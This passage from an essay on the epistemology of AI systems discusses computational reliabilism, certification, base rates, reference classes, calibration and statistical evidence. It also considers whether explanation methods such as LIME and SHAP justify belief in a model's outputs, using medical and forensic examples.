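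Durán's main reason is that the network's categories had no connection with law, psychology or research on crime. The classifier did well on some indicators of the first type, such as validation, but met none of the second. He considers good technical performance necessary but not sufficient for justification.

This is hard to reconcile with his definition of reliability. If a reliable system is one whose outputs are mostly true, a classifier that correctly picked out criminals in new photographs would be reliable, even if nobody could say why. Durán could reply that without a theory connecting faces to crime, nobody has grounds to expect that success with 1,856 photographs will carry over to other people. That is a good reply, but it makes scientific fit one kind of evidence for reliability, which other evidence might replace. He allows clinical trials to help make up for the missing theory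 behind the imaginary drug-finding system. If trials can do that, he needs a further reason why no amount of testing could do the same for faces. The problem Bowyer and colleagues raise about the labels would be a better reason than the general defects of accuracy, because a test cannot show that outputs are true if there is no settled fact for them to match.

### Does the user need evidence of reliability?

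Two doctors in different hospitals see the same flag, but only one has software that works. By Durán's definition, only that doctor's belief is justified, though neither doctor can tell whether her own software works.

A pure reliabilist would accept that a person can gain knowledge from a reliable computer without showing that it is reliable, and would require nothing more. Durán and Formanek agree with the first point, but they also want to account for the trouble that scientists take to test their methods. They therefore add that anyone who holds that a method for checking the computer is reliable has to give reasons. This requirement brings back the JJ-principle, which states that a method can produce justified beliefs only if the method itself is justified.

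Durán and Formanek's example is Thomas Schelling's model of how neighbourhoods become segregated, which starts from randomly placed households. If the program that places the households does not do so randomly, researchers cannot trust the results, even if the rest of the simulation is flawless. The researchers therefore need a chain of reliable processes, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where it ends. A pure reliabilist can end the chain with any process that is in fact reliable. Ending it is harder for Durán and Formanek, because their second step requires reasons for each method of checking.

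Much of the tension goes away if we separate the belief that the patient has sepsis from the belief that the software is reliable. If externalists are right, the software's reliability may be enough to justify the first belief, but the second needs evidence such as trials. The separation doesn't help a doctor who infers that the patient has sepsis from her belief that the software is reliable, as most professionals probably do. Without evidence of reliability, her conclusion rests on an unjustified premise, even if that premise is true.

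Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, call computational reliabilism a hybrid theory because it involves both external and internal justification. A belief has external justification if the process behind it is in fact reliable, while internal justification consists of a person's reasons for thinking the process is reliable. Schmidt and Blatt want the theory to guide people who must decide which systems to trust, and those people have only internal justification to rely on. This seems right for professional decisions, since a doctor can follow the instruction "believe the software if it is reliable" only by looking for evidence that it is.

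She can also hold her belief with more or less confidence. Ferrario's 2024 work concerns credences, or degrees of confidence, and Ferrario and colleagues treat reliability as a matter of degree. Suppose that 40 per cent of the patients whom the software flags in her hospital turn out to have sepsis. If she knows this, and knows nothing about the man except that the software flagged him, she could justifiably be 40 per cent confident that he has sepsis, but she could not justifiably believe outright that he does. To be more precise about her confidence, she needs to know more about how the software performs on patients like hers.

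### Relying on a certificate

Many users could not assess this evidence even if they had it. Schmidt and Blatt discuss a rescue robot from the German project KIARA that explores places that may have dangerous radiation. A police officer in a suspected bomb laboratory would rely on the robot's radiation map. Hundreds of developers may have contributed to the software, and the officer cannot check their work.

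They propose that people like the officer should rely on certifiers, institutions that test systems against recognised standards and are open to criticism from other experts. A certifier would need what they call a construction model, which lists a system's main parts and design choices, the problems its developers foresee and what the developers have done about them. The certifier could also run something like a clinical trial.

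A certifier would have to examine the users as well as the machine. Suppose the robot's screen labels an object "door, 100%". A novice may conclude that it is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. The same output leads to a reliable belief in one person and an unreliable one in another, so Schmidt and Blatt assign reliability to the whole process, including how the user interprets the output. The radiation map was designed for radiation from solid objects, so it may mislead an officer in a laboratory where the contamination is not solid. Gamma rays can also mask alpha and beta rays. An officer who does not know these limits may form false beliefs from a map that works as intended, so Schmidt and Blatt want certification to cover training.

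Like Ma and Valton, they think the standard should rise with the stakes, so a map that people use to avoid radiation has to meet a high standard.

Certification is a sensible answer for lay users, but they still need grounds to trust the certifier. Schmidt and Blatt think users in liberal democracies usually have such grounds, because free speech allows critics to expose misconduct. This is a reason to expect that a corrupt certifier will be found out eventually, but a much weaker reason to trust a particular certificate today.

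A certificate also describes a system as it was when someone tested it. Both doctors could have a certificate for the same product, and the faulty update would not change what it says. Certification would give both of them reasons for their beliefs, but they could not use it to determine which hospital has the working software. Somebody would have to retest the software after each update to find that out.

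### Alvarado's three challenges

*Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (Alvarado, 2024) raises three difficulties for the theory. Durán's chapter cites it in a footnote without answering it, but Durán and others have made points relevant to each difficulty.

The first is about how warrant, or justification, gets from the indicators to the output. A vendor may employ excellent experts and follow every protocol, and still sell software that misses half of all sepsis cases. It is not obvious how the experts' competence justifies a doctor's belief in the software's output about one patient. In a preprint of his chapter, Durán wrote that indicators have a "reliability-conferring property" and declined to discuss its nature. In the published version, he writes more cautiously that indicators either have such a property or serve as means of conferring reliability, and he denies making any strong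 metaphysical commitment. He compares them to what makes a microscope reliable, namely a design based on the laws of optics, a skilled observer and a scientific community that can judge what the observer reports.

The comparison is helpful, but it conflates indicators that make a system reliable with indicators that give evidence of its reliability. Well-made lenses help produce accurate images. The approval of other scientists doesn't change the lenses, but it gives people who have never used the microscope evidence that it works. Similarly, careful data collection makes software more reliable, while a favourable audit of the finished product is evidence that it is reliable. Neither has to transfer justification directly to an output. If we accept this, social acceptance does not make a system reliable unless criticism leads someone to improve the system or the way people use it.

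Alvarado's second challenge is that features inside a system may be essential to its reliability. If so, external indicators alone might not be enough to show that the system is reliable. Durán and Jongsma had already accepted transparency as an additional indicator, although they argue that the methods used to explain algorithms are opaque too. They even call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a black box is reliable, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism does not require it. They leave open how transparency and computational reliabilism should work together.

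A more modest version of the theory can allow some knowledge of a system's design without requiring anyone to trace how it reached a particular output. Durán's technical indicators already include the choice of a system's architecture and the handling of its code, which are facts about the inside of the system. An engineer can know that BenevolentAI uses a well-tested method for searching networks without being able to follow the search that led to baricitinib. However, this version of the theory no longer relies only on what is external to the algorithm.

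The third challenge is that when an opaque system goes wrong, people may be unable to tell why, and so unable to predict when it will happen again. Durán says that if failures persist, the system's propensity changes and it eventually counts as unreliable. This is true but does not help anyone find the fault. Schmidt and Blatt agree with Alvarado that assessors need some information about how a system works to get an idea of where errors might come from, and their construction model is meant to supply it. A certifier could learn from the model that the radiation map assumes solid sources, but it would be less useful for faults that the developers had not foreseen.

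People can find some of these faults without looking inside a system, provided that its developers publish enough about their data for others to know what to test. Bowyer and colleagues identified the likely problem with both face classifiers from published descriptions of the photographs alone. Someone could test their diagnosis by photographing convicted and unconvicted men with the same camera in the same room and checking whether the networks could still distinguish them.

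### Indicators that conflict

Durán gives no method for combining indicators when they conflict, and he lists such conflicts, along with the indicators' order and weight, among the issues he does not fully resolve. He says that indicators come in degrees, that none is decisive for every system, and that their importance depends on the context and on people's values and goals.

The theory's proponents emphasise different indicators. Durán and Formanek rank verification and validation above expert knowledge, because an expert's judgement can be idiosyncratic, but they offer no way to measure the difference. Durán and Jongsma emphasise expert knowledge most, because medicine depends so heavily on it. Each approach may suit its subject, but a hospital buying medical software has to consider both the test results and its specialists' opinions.

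Suppose sepsis software does very well in trials, but it relies on a pattern that no specialist can connect with sepsis, and the intensive care doctors distrust it. A hospital that always defers to the specialists will reject any system that uses a real pattern they don't yet know about, but one that always goes by the trial results could end up with the medical equivalent of the face classifier.

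The hospital would do better to find out why the indicators conflict. The specialists might suspect, for instance, that the software does well in trials only because it responds to nurses' orders for blood cultures. The hospital could then test it on patients before anyone had ordered a culture. If it still identified those who went on to develop sepsis, the specialists would have less reason to distrust it. If it did much worse, the trials would have overstated its usefulness to a doctor who had not already suspected sepsis.

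## Does a good track record justify belief in one particular output?

Suppose that 2 per cent of a hospital's patients have a certain disease, and that a classifier for it has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90 per cent. Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people whom it clears. For every 1,000 patients, the results look like this:

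| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 882 | 884 |

The classifier is right about 900 of the 1,000 patients, so its accuracy is 90 per cent. But only 18 of the 116 patients it flags are ill. A flagged patient therefore has about a 15.5 per cent chance of being ill, and a doctor who believed every flag would usually be wrong.

This result depends on the base rate, which is the share of patients who have the disease before anyone tests them. In general:

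P(ill, given a flag) = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

If 20 per cent of patients had the disease, the same classifier would flag 180 ill people and 80 healthy ones, so a flagged patient would have about a 69 per cent chance of being ill. At a base rate of 2 per cent, specificity would have to exceed about 98.2 per cent before a flagged patient was more likely to be ill than healthy. A vendor who advertises only sensitivity and specificity has not given the doctor enough information to work out how likely a flagged patient is to be ill.

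Accuracy is an even worse guide. A program that labelled everyone healthy would be right about 98 per cent of these patients and would never find an ill one. Vandenburgh points out in *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) that any model that rarely diagnoses a disease this uncommon will produce mostly true beliefs, even if its outputs depend little on who is ill.

A process reliabilist first has to say which process produced the doctor's belief. It could be described as believing the classifier's outputs, which leads to a true belief 90 per cent of the time, or as believing its flags, which leads to a true belief 15.5 per cent of the time. Epistemologists call the difficulty of choosing between such descriptions the generality problem. Here the choice is easy, because the 90 per cent comes mostly from the 882 healthy people whom the classifier cleared, and its success with them is no reason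 to believe a flag. Belief about a flagged patient therefore has to be justified by the reliability of flags. By that standard, the doctor is not justified in believing that the patient is ill, but she is justified in being about 15 per cent confident of it. That is nearly eight times as confident as she should have been before the flag, and it may be enough for ordering another test.

The right measure depends on the user's aim. Palermos (2023) argues that reliabilists have neglected specificity and recall (also called sensitivity). Both matter to someone who wants to identify most or all of the people who have caught a virus. An infection-control nurse might be pleased that the classifier finds 18 of the 20 cases, and could accept 98 false alarms if a second test would rule them out.

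### Which patients count?

The 15.5 per cent is an average over everyone the classifier flags. If the patient is an 80-year-old man who smokes, the doctor wants to know how often flags are right for people like him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes global reliability, across all or many uses of a process, from local reliability, in situations linked to the one at hand. The doctor wants to know the local reliability, but her patient belongs to many groups, and the classifier may do better in some than in others. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this the problem of the reference class. To find the probability of a single event, we must first assign it to a class of events, and different classes give different probabilities.

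Many systems give a score instead of a flag, and people often use calibration to explain what a score means. Scores are calibrated if, for every value r, a share r of the people who get that score have the outcome. For example, 80 per cent of the patients with a score of 0.8 would be ill. Calibrated scores can still be useless for telling ill patients from healthy ones. If 20 of 1,000 patients are ill, a program that gives all 1,000 a score of 0.02 is perfectly calibrated.

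Calibration also leaves the reference class problem unsolved, as Hu shows in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024). She imagines an algorithm that gives a score of 8 to people in eight equally large groups, which differ by race, age and sex. One of these people is Emily, a white woman aged 20. Hu's figures imply the following risks for her:

| People with a score of 8 | Share with the outcome |
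|---|---|
| Everyone | 80% |
| White people | 80% |
| 20-year-olds | 80% |
| Women | 67.5% |
| White women | 65% |
| White women aged 20 | 70% |

The algorithm is calibrated by race and by age but not by sex. Hu argues against the common view that a score calibrated within racial groups "means the same thing" whatever a person's race. The score would mean the same thing only if race were the right reference class for everyone. If it were, learning that Emily is a woman, or that she has a disability, should never change anyone's estimate.

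Calibrating within more groups helps, but it cannot fully justify belief in an individual score. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated within every group, because any other predictor is miscalibrated within the group of people it is wrong about. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) adds that several models can fit the data equally well across a large collection of groups and still disagree widely about individuals. Two hospitals could therefore buy software with equally good records and get very different scores for the same patient.

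*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) denies that the reference class problem is really a problem. It argues that people construct probabilities by making predictions with models, so they don't need a unique true probability of Emily's outcome. That may remove the metaphysical puzzle, but a doctor would still have to decide which figure to use. Hu notes that the philosopher Alan Hájek is pessimistic about rules such as taking the narrowest group with good statistics. One practical difficulty with this rule is that narrower groups contain fewer people, and a group with only Emily in it would have no track record. Kotsoglou (2022), in *The Specific Evidence Rule*, thinks the reference class problem rests on assumptions nobody has to accept, including what he calls a "wholesale approach" to making decisions.

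Sometimes the choice of group doesn't matter. Emily's risk is between 65 and 80 per cent whichever group in the table is used, so someone who had only these figures could justifiably believe that the outcome is more likely than not, but not that her risk is exactly 80 per cent. If a decision depended on whether her risk was above 75 per cent, they would need to find out more about her.

### When the patients change

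A track record describes past cases, whereas PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning theory offers guarantees about future ones. Roughly, a system that learns from enough cases will very probably make few errors on new ones, as long as they come from the same distribution. *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI* (2026) objects that a learner with finite data cannot justify the assumption about the distribution, and calls the reasoning circular. The objection is fair if a vendor presents such a guarantee as proof that software will work in a new hospital. But the hospital can compare its patients with those in the test data, and can run the software for a few months without showing anyone the results. These checks provide ordinary inductive evidence, which could still mislead the hospital if its patients changed later.

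Vandenburgh imagines a Covid detector that mistakes SARS for Covid. Suppose it flags everyone who has either disease and nobody else. In a hospital with 100 Covid patients and one SARS patient, 100 of its 101 flags are right. In a hospital with 100 of each, half the flags are wrong, although the software detects Covid equally well in both hospitals. Vandenburgh thinks that a correct diagnosis in the second hospital is not knowledge, because the patient could easily have been one with SARS. He compares this to Alvin Goldman's example of a man driving through an area full of fake barns who happens to look at one of the few real ones.

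People may also change their behaviour once they know how an algorithm works. If job applicants learn which phrases improve their ranking, they will use them, and the phrases will become weaker evidence of ability. But a system need not withstand every conceivable change. Researchers have altered a classifier's output by changing a single pixel of a picture. Vandenburgh argues that such attacks undermine knowledge only where someone is likely enough to attempt them, just as people can learn things from honest witnesses even though convincing liars exist.

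### True by luck

Vandenburgh's main argument concerns systems that give right answers for the wrong reasons. His example comes from DeGrave and colleagues' 2021 study of Covid detectors. A hospital trains a model on chest X-rays, with the Covid cases taken from one public collection and the rest from another. The collections differ in how much space appears above the patients' shoulders, and the model learns to use this difference. It does very well in tests and may do reasonably well in practice.

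Vandenburgh accepts that the hospital's doctors could be justified in believing this model, and that most of their beliefs would be true, but he denies that they would have knowledge. Someone who looks at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time has a justified true belief about the time but does not know it. Similarly, a doctor may correctly believe that a patient has Covid, but not know it, if the model flagged the patient partly because of how he was standing.

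To make this more precise, Vandenburgh uses the safety condition, on which a person knows something only if her belief could not easily have been false. The belief must also be true in similar situations where she would still hold it. If a healthy man had stood in the same position for his X-ray, the model might have flagged him as well, so the doctor's belief is unsafe. DeGrave and colleagues tested something close to this by generating images that combined healthy lungs with background features from Covid patients' X-rays, and the model did worse on them.

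A model can use an irrelevant feature and still support safe beliefs. Vandenburgh describes a model that has to report whether x is 0 or 1. It calculates z = x + 0.3xy, where y is an irrelevant feature that is also 0 or 1, and reports 1 if z is above 0.5. z is 0 when x is 0, and either 1 or 1.3 when x is 1, so y can change z but never the answer. Evidence that a model uses an irrelevant feature is therefore a warning, but it doesn't prove that the model's outputs are unsafe.

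A reliabilist could reply that the shoulder problem would cause errors once radiographers started positioning patients differently, and that varied tests would reveal it. This is true of many faults, but a model that identified gulls by the water behind them might stay accurate as long as gulls stayed near water. A reliabilist who cares only about accuracy in real use has no objection to that model, while Vandenburgh would say that its users do not know they are looking at gulls.

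He concludes that a system is trustworthy only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct, because people need knowledge before they can stop inquiring or act. This requirement is too strong for action, since a doctor can be right to start antibiotics without knowing that the patient has sepsis. It is more plausible for stopping an inquiry, as when a doctor cancels the remaining tests because the software has cleared a patient.

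### Is a prediction about a person only a statistic?

Vandenburgh also compares some outputs to purely statistical evidence, which philosophers and lawyers have long argued about. In the best-known case, a bus causes a crash, and the only evidence of who owns it is that the Blue Bus Company runs 80 per cent of the city's buses. The company is probably responsible, but most people think a court should not hold it liable on this evidence. They would be much more willing to rely on a witness who said they saw a blue bus, even if such witnesses were right only 80 per cent of the time.

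The safety condition offers an explanation. The company would run 80 per cent of the buses no matter who caused the crash, but the witness would probably have given a different report if the bus had been red. An AI system's output can resemble either kind of evidence. The sepsis flag depends on the patient's lactate and blood pressure, which would probably have been different if he had been well. A hiring score that depended on an applicant's postcode would be similar to the 80 per cent figure, since she would live at the same address whether or not she was good at the job.

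*Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions* (2023) also argues that some software provides more than statistics. It raises problems for predictions of reoffending like those in the American case State v. Loomis, but argues that some probabilities computed by software can meet a court's standard of proof. *Statistical evidence and algorithmic decision-making* (Holm 2023) considers a bank that cannot observe whether an applicant will default and predicts it from facts such as the applicant's employment and credit history. Holm draws on the debate about statistical evidence to argue against using algorithms to allocate resources in this way. If that argument works, it seems to count equally against a loan officer who relies on the same facts.

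Philosophers disagree about what purely statistical evidence lacks. Martin Smith proposes that it lacks "normic support". Evidence gives a claim normic support if a special explanation would be needed should the claim turn out false despite the evidence. The witness's being wrong would need a special explanation, such as bad light or a lie, but no such explanation is needed if another company's bus caused the crash. The flags in the opening example would also fail Smith's test, since most of them are wrong. Blome-Tillmann, in *Statistical Evidence, Normalcy, and the Gatecrasher Paradox*, offers a counterexample to Smith's proposal and argues that normic support cannot explain people's reluctance to rely on bare statistics.

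Safety also faces a difficulty if, as Vandenburgh suggests, a possible error counts as nearby when its probability is above some threshold. If the Blue Bus Company ran 99.99 per cent of the buses, the possibility that another company caused the crash might fall below the threshold. The belief that Blue Bus was responsible would then be safe, although the evidence would still be statistical.

### Rare but serious errors

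Even a very good track record can fail to reveal grave errors. If a system makes a grave error in one of every 10,000 cases, a trial with 3,000 patients has about a 74 per cent chance of containing none. Paul Humphreys argued in a 2020 talk that a single egregious error can be enough reason to stop judging a system reliable, even if it barely changes the error rate.

*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) treats this as a serious challenge to its own theory. Durán imagines face recognition software that has a flawless record of identifying suspects until it picks out an innocent person. He also discusses the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds after its launch in 1996. Its guidance software tried to convert a 64-bit number that was too large to fit in 16 bits. The engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, where it had worked, without properly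 checking that it suited the new rocket's flight.

Durán proposes four conditions for deciding what to do after such an error:

- The error may have been a random glitch. People should run the algorithm again, independently and under similar conditions. If the same error recurs, it is probably systematic. If not, they may put it down to bad luck and go on regarding the system as reliable.
- Circumstances may have changed, as when people began wearing masks in front of face recognition cameras. Users should then suspend their judgement that the system is reliable until the old conditions return or developers adapt it.
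- People may have relied on the wrong reliability indicator, such as facial measurements as signs of criminality. They should replace it if a better one is available to them.
- Nobody may have thought of an indicator that was needed. NarxCare, a system that scores American patients for opioid risk, wrongly flagged a woman called Kathryn because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Durán relies on doctors and other people to catch such errors by checking and debating the outputs.

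The first condition will seldom excuse a trained classifier's errors, because most classifiers always give the same output for the same input. Rerunning one may expose a passing hardware fault, but almost every misclassification will recur and count as systematic. A reviewer pointed out that a rocket that has exploded can't be rerun, and Durán agrees and treats Ariane 5 as a case of wrong indicators. Human checks could have helped Kathryn, but software would be of little use if people had to check every output. Durán therefore reserves these checks for critical outputs, such as a flag that could lead a doctor to refuse someone pain relief. He concedes that this partly returns to a human-centred epistemology, and that his conditions probably won't cover every serious error.

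Durán notes that Humphreys does not say how to tell a serious error from an ordinary one. An error might be serious because of the harm it does, as when an innocent man goes to prison. Ma and Valton disagree with the purists about whether harm can affect what people are justified in believing, or only what they should do. But an error might also be serious because it shows that a system works in the wrong way. Durán cites the well-known example of a classifier that mistook a husky for a wolf because there was snow in the picture. One such mistake hardly changes the error rate, but it is strong evidence that the classifier has been using snow to identify wolves, and so a reason to doubt its correct answers too. Humphreys's claim is most convincing for errors of this kind.

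### Support for a single output

Some methods try to indicate how well the training data support each output. An early example is the "epistemic classifier", built at GE's research arm and described in *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning* (Virani, Iyer and Yang, 2020). It labels each output of an ordinary neural network "I know", "I may know" or "I don't know".

For each new input, the method looks for training cases that are similar to it in one or more layers of the network, then collects the labels of these neighbours. If all the labels match the network's prediction, the result is "I know". If only some match, it is "I may know". If none match, or if any of the layers has no neighbours close enough, it is "I don't know".

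Virani and colleagues tried this on a standard set of handwritten digits, which their network classified correctly about 96 per cent of the time. One version of the method gave "I know" for 59 per cent of the digits, and the network classified 99.7 per cent of those correctly. It also classified 91 per cent of the others correctly, so the method withheld "I know" from many correct answers. The researchers then altered the images to mislead the network. A common alternative, which accepts an output if the network's confidence is high enough, accepted 85 per cent of the outputs, though fewer than 3 per cent of these were correct. The neighbour method gave "I know" for practically none. It did less well with altered pictures of traffic signs, where it gave "I know" for 14 per cent and nearly all of those outputs were wrong.

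The method was too slow for the largest networks of the time, and Virani and colleagues admit that two images with similar pixels may show quite different things. A philosophical limitation is that the method chooses a new reference class, the neighbours, for each input, so the result depends on what it counts as similar. In the Covid example, the nearest neighbours of an X-ray might all come from the same collection and have the same space above the shoulders. The method could then output "I know" in the kind of case that worries Vandenburgh.

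Another approach is abstention, or selective prediction, in which a system gives no output when its confidence is too low. Suppose the classifier in the opening example withheld 86 of its 116 flags, and 15 of the 30 patients it still flagged were ill. A doctor could then be 50 per cent confident, rather than 15.5 per cent, that a flagged patient was ill. But three ill patients would be among the 86, and the staff would have to find them by other means.

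Abstention works badly if a system is confident when it should not be. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) presents a theoretical result that a predictor's overconfidence becomes rarer as training progresses. The result assumes that training brings the predictor's probabilities close to those an ideal reasoner would reach from the same data, for nearly all the questions users go on to ask. A hospital would still need evidence that its own software meets this assumption. The paper acknowledges that safety-critical uses may call for extra caution, such as wide confidence intervals.

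*Knowledization* (2026) lists three questions that even a well-calibrated score leaves open: whether the observations can distinguish between the possibilities, which source supports the claim, and whether the evidence warrants more than a tentative conclusion. For instance, a score of 95 per cent from the Covid model does not show whether the evidence came from the patient's lungs or from the space above his shoulders. A radiologist could crop out that space and run the model again. If the score fell sharply, she would have a reason to doubt this diagnosis, even if the model had been right about every previous patient.

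## Does an explanation of an output make it more justified?

The radiologist who crops the X-ray must already suspect that the model uses the space above the shoulders. Explanation methods can suggest to users what to check. Most are post hoc, which means they use a second program to explain the model's output. The alternative is a model simple enough to follow without one.

### What each method shows

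Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which approximates a complex model with a simple one in the neighbourhood of a single case. Their example is a model that predicts that a patient has flu. LIME works in five steps:

1. It describes the case in terms a person can recognise, here the symptoms in the patient's record.
2. It makes many variants of the case by removing some of these items at random.
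3. It runs the model on every variant and records the output.
4. It gives more weight to variants that are closer to the original.
5. It fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few items, to the recorded outputs.

The weights are the explanation. In the example, sneezing and headache count towards flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. More formally, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises

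L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the complex model, and πₓ weights each variant by how close it is to the case x. L is the weighted sum of the squared differences between the outputs of f and g, so it measures how badly g misrepresents f near x. Ω measures how complicated g is, so the explanation is a compromise between accuracy and simplicity.

LIME shows a doctor which symptoms affected the output for patients much like this one, but not how the model treats other patients. It also can't express some kinds of model behaviour. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". LIME explains pictures by the presence or absence of patches, and no patch is responsible for the tone. Because LIME picks its variants at random, it may also give somewhat different weights on a second run, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not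 to overlook this uncertainty.

Lundberg and Lee proposed SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP divides the credit for an output among the features of a case, using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. Suppose a program scores patients on lactate and blood pressure alone, its average score is 10 per cent, and this patient's score is 40. If we keep his lactate and substitute other patients' blood pressures, the average score is 20 per cent. If we keep only his blood pressure, it is 14. Lactate therefore adds 10 points when we count it first (20 − 10) and 26 when we count it second (40 − 14). Its Shapley value is the average of these, 18. Blood pressure gets 12, the average of 4 and 20, and the two values add up to the 30-point difference between this patient's score and the average.

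According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), the Shapley value is the only attribution method that has all four of these formal properties: the values add up to the whole difference, features that contribute equally get equal values, a feature that makes no difference gets zero, and when two models are added together, each feature's values are added too. But a doctor who sees "lactate: 18" doesn't learn that lactate adds far more when blood pressure is low. Exact calculation is also impractical with many features. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that Lundberg and Lee's approximations assume that features are independent and the model is linear. Lactate and blood pressure are not independent in septic patients, so the method may rely on scores for combinations that hardly any real patient has.

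Heat maps, also called saliency maps, colour the parts of a picture that most influenced the output. They don't show what the model detected in those parts. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) shows that the maps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same for one photograph of a dog.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "Had his lactate been normal, the software would not have flagged him." *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed these explanations for people who want to understand a decision, contest it or get a different one next time. Users don't need to know how the model works. However, a normal blood pressure might also have removed the flag, and the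 explanation leaves that out. It also describes a change to the data rather than to the patient's illness, since lowering his lactate would not cure an infection.

A model that is interpretable by design doesn't need these methods. One of Rudin's examples is a list of three if-then rules that predicts reoffending from a person's age and number of past crimes. Anyone can read the whole model and work out its prediction by hand. The rules still don't show why the pattern holds, or whether it holds for a particular defendant.

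### The transparency view

Durán rejects the view that explanations of this kind are what justify belief in an output. On this transparency view, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if someone has shown her, directly or indirectly, the path by which the algorithm reached it, and she has reasons to believe that the algorithm took that path. Durán reads LIME's flu explanation as an attempt to show such a path.

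The definition is too strict, because it would deny justification to a nurse who reads a thermometer without knowing how it works. It is also too lenient. Suppose someone proves to a doctor that the Covid detector flagged her patient because of the space above his shoulders. She now meets both conditions, but she has less reason to believe the diagnosis than before. A defender of the view therefore has to add that the path must be a good one, and people can judge that only by comparing it with what they know about the disease. Durán allows for this in a footnote on the classifier of "criminal" faces. He says that a defender of post hoc methods could object that the network did not use features that matter to the study of crime, and could in principle find grounds for a belief this way.

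### Is the explainer another black box?

Durán and Jongsma have a more general objection. Let A be an opaque algorithm that classifies skin cancers, and P a program that explains A by relating the size, shape and colour of a mole to the diagnosis. The user has only an appealing picture from P, such as a heat map or a decision tree, and a belief that it represents A. But P may have left out variables that matter or grouped cases in a biased way. Durán and Jongsma conclude that the user is not justified in believing that A is transparent until someone shows that P is transparent too, which raises the same question about P.

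This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that only transparency can justify belief. Durán and Jongsma themselves, however, hold that an opaque algorithm can justify beliefs about patients if it is reliable. By the same reasoning, an opaque explainer can justify beliefs about A if its explanations reliably match what A does. Some explainers are also much less opaque than the models they explain. LIME's procedure, for example, can be written in a few lines, although nobody could check its thousands of samples by hand.

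The same regress arises for reliability indicators. A hospital may judge its software reliable because of a trial, and trust the trial because of the statisticians who ran it and the programs they used. Durán and Formanek admitted they could not say where such a chain ends. If a hospital may reasonably stop at well-tested trial methods, it may also stop at a well-tested explainer.

A model's predictions are easier to test than explanations of them. In most cases, a hospital eventually finds out whether a patient it treated had sepsis. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out that there is no ground truth for the correct explanation. Researchers can partly get round this by testing an explainer on a simple model whose workings they know, but an explainer that succeeds there may still fail on a large network.

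### How faithful are the explanations?

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what produced the output. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how closely LIME's simple model reproduces the complex model's outputs on variants of the input, and showing users the result. A poor fit is a clear warning, but a good fit is less conclusive because two models can give the same outputs while using different features.

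An explanation can predict a model's outputs well and still be false as an account of how the model works. Rudin thinks this happened when the news organisation ProPublica accused the COMPAS software of racial bias. ProPublica, which had no access to COMPAS itself, fitted a simple model to the software's scores and found that race mattered in that model. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so COMPAS may have used only those. In that case, "he got a high score because he is black" would be a false explanation, even if it predicted the scores. Someone with access to a model could avoid this mistake by rerunning it with only the entry for race changed.

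Tests of faithfulness usually rely on changing the input, but they can contradict each other. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares three common measures. "Sufficiency" is the fall in the model's score when it sees only the features the explanation picks out, so a small fall is good. "Comprehensiveness" is the fall when those features are removed, so a large fall is good. "Infidelity" is the average squared error in using the explanation to predict how changes to the input will change the score. The paper shows that any two of these measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

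An invented example shows how. Software gives a patient a score of 0.90, and two rival explanations each name one finding:

| Explanation | Score with only this finding | Score without it | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lactate" | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| "Pulse" | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

"Lactate" is the better explanation by sufficiency, because lactate alone nearly reproduces the score, but the worse one by comprehensiveness, because the patient's low blood pressure keeps the score high without it. Neither measure is mistaken, and Shanklin and colleagues argue that the general idea of faithfulness doesn't settle which to use. People have to decide, they argue, by asking what the explanation claims and what it is for. A doctor who wants to know whether the findings on her screen could support the flag by themselves should care about sufficiency. If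 she suspects that the laboratory got the lactate wrong, she needs comprehensiveness, which measures how much the score changes without it.

Recent results are mixed even when researchers agree on a measure. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested explanations of a small decision model on 100 cases. LIME and two Shapley methods did better on sufficiency and comprehensiveness than removing one word at a time or choosing words at random, but the scores depended on how the researchers removed words. On one task, the comprehensiveness score of a standard version of SHAP fell from 0.658 to 0.584 when a placeholder replaced each missing word. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports a harder test, in which researchers altered 116 internal features of a language model. SHAP's values had a correlation of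 about 0.26 with how much each feature mattered, and practically none with whether it pushed the output up or down. The test used features inside a network rather than findings in a medical chart, so the result may not carry over to medicine. If it did, a doctor could not trust an explanation even to show whether lactate had raised or lowered the score.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that methods based on gradients measure how sensitive an output is to tiny changes, which does not predict the effect of the larger changes people care about. It also argues that methods that remove parts of the input give the model inputs unlike those it learned from, so its response may reveal little about how it handles normal inputs.

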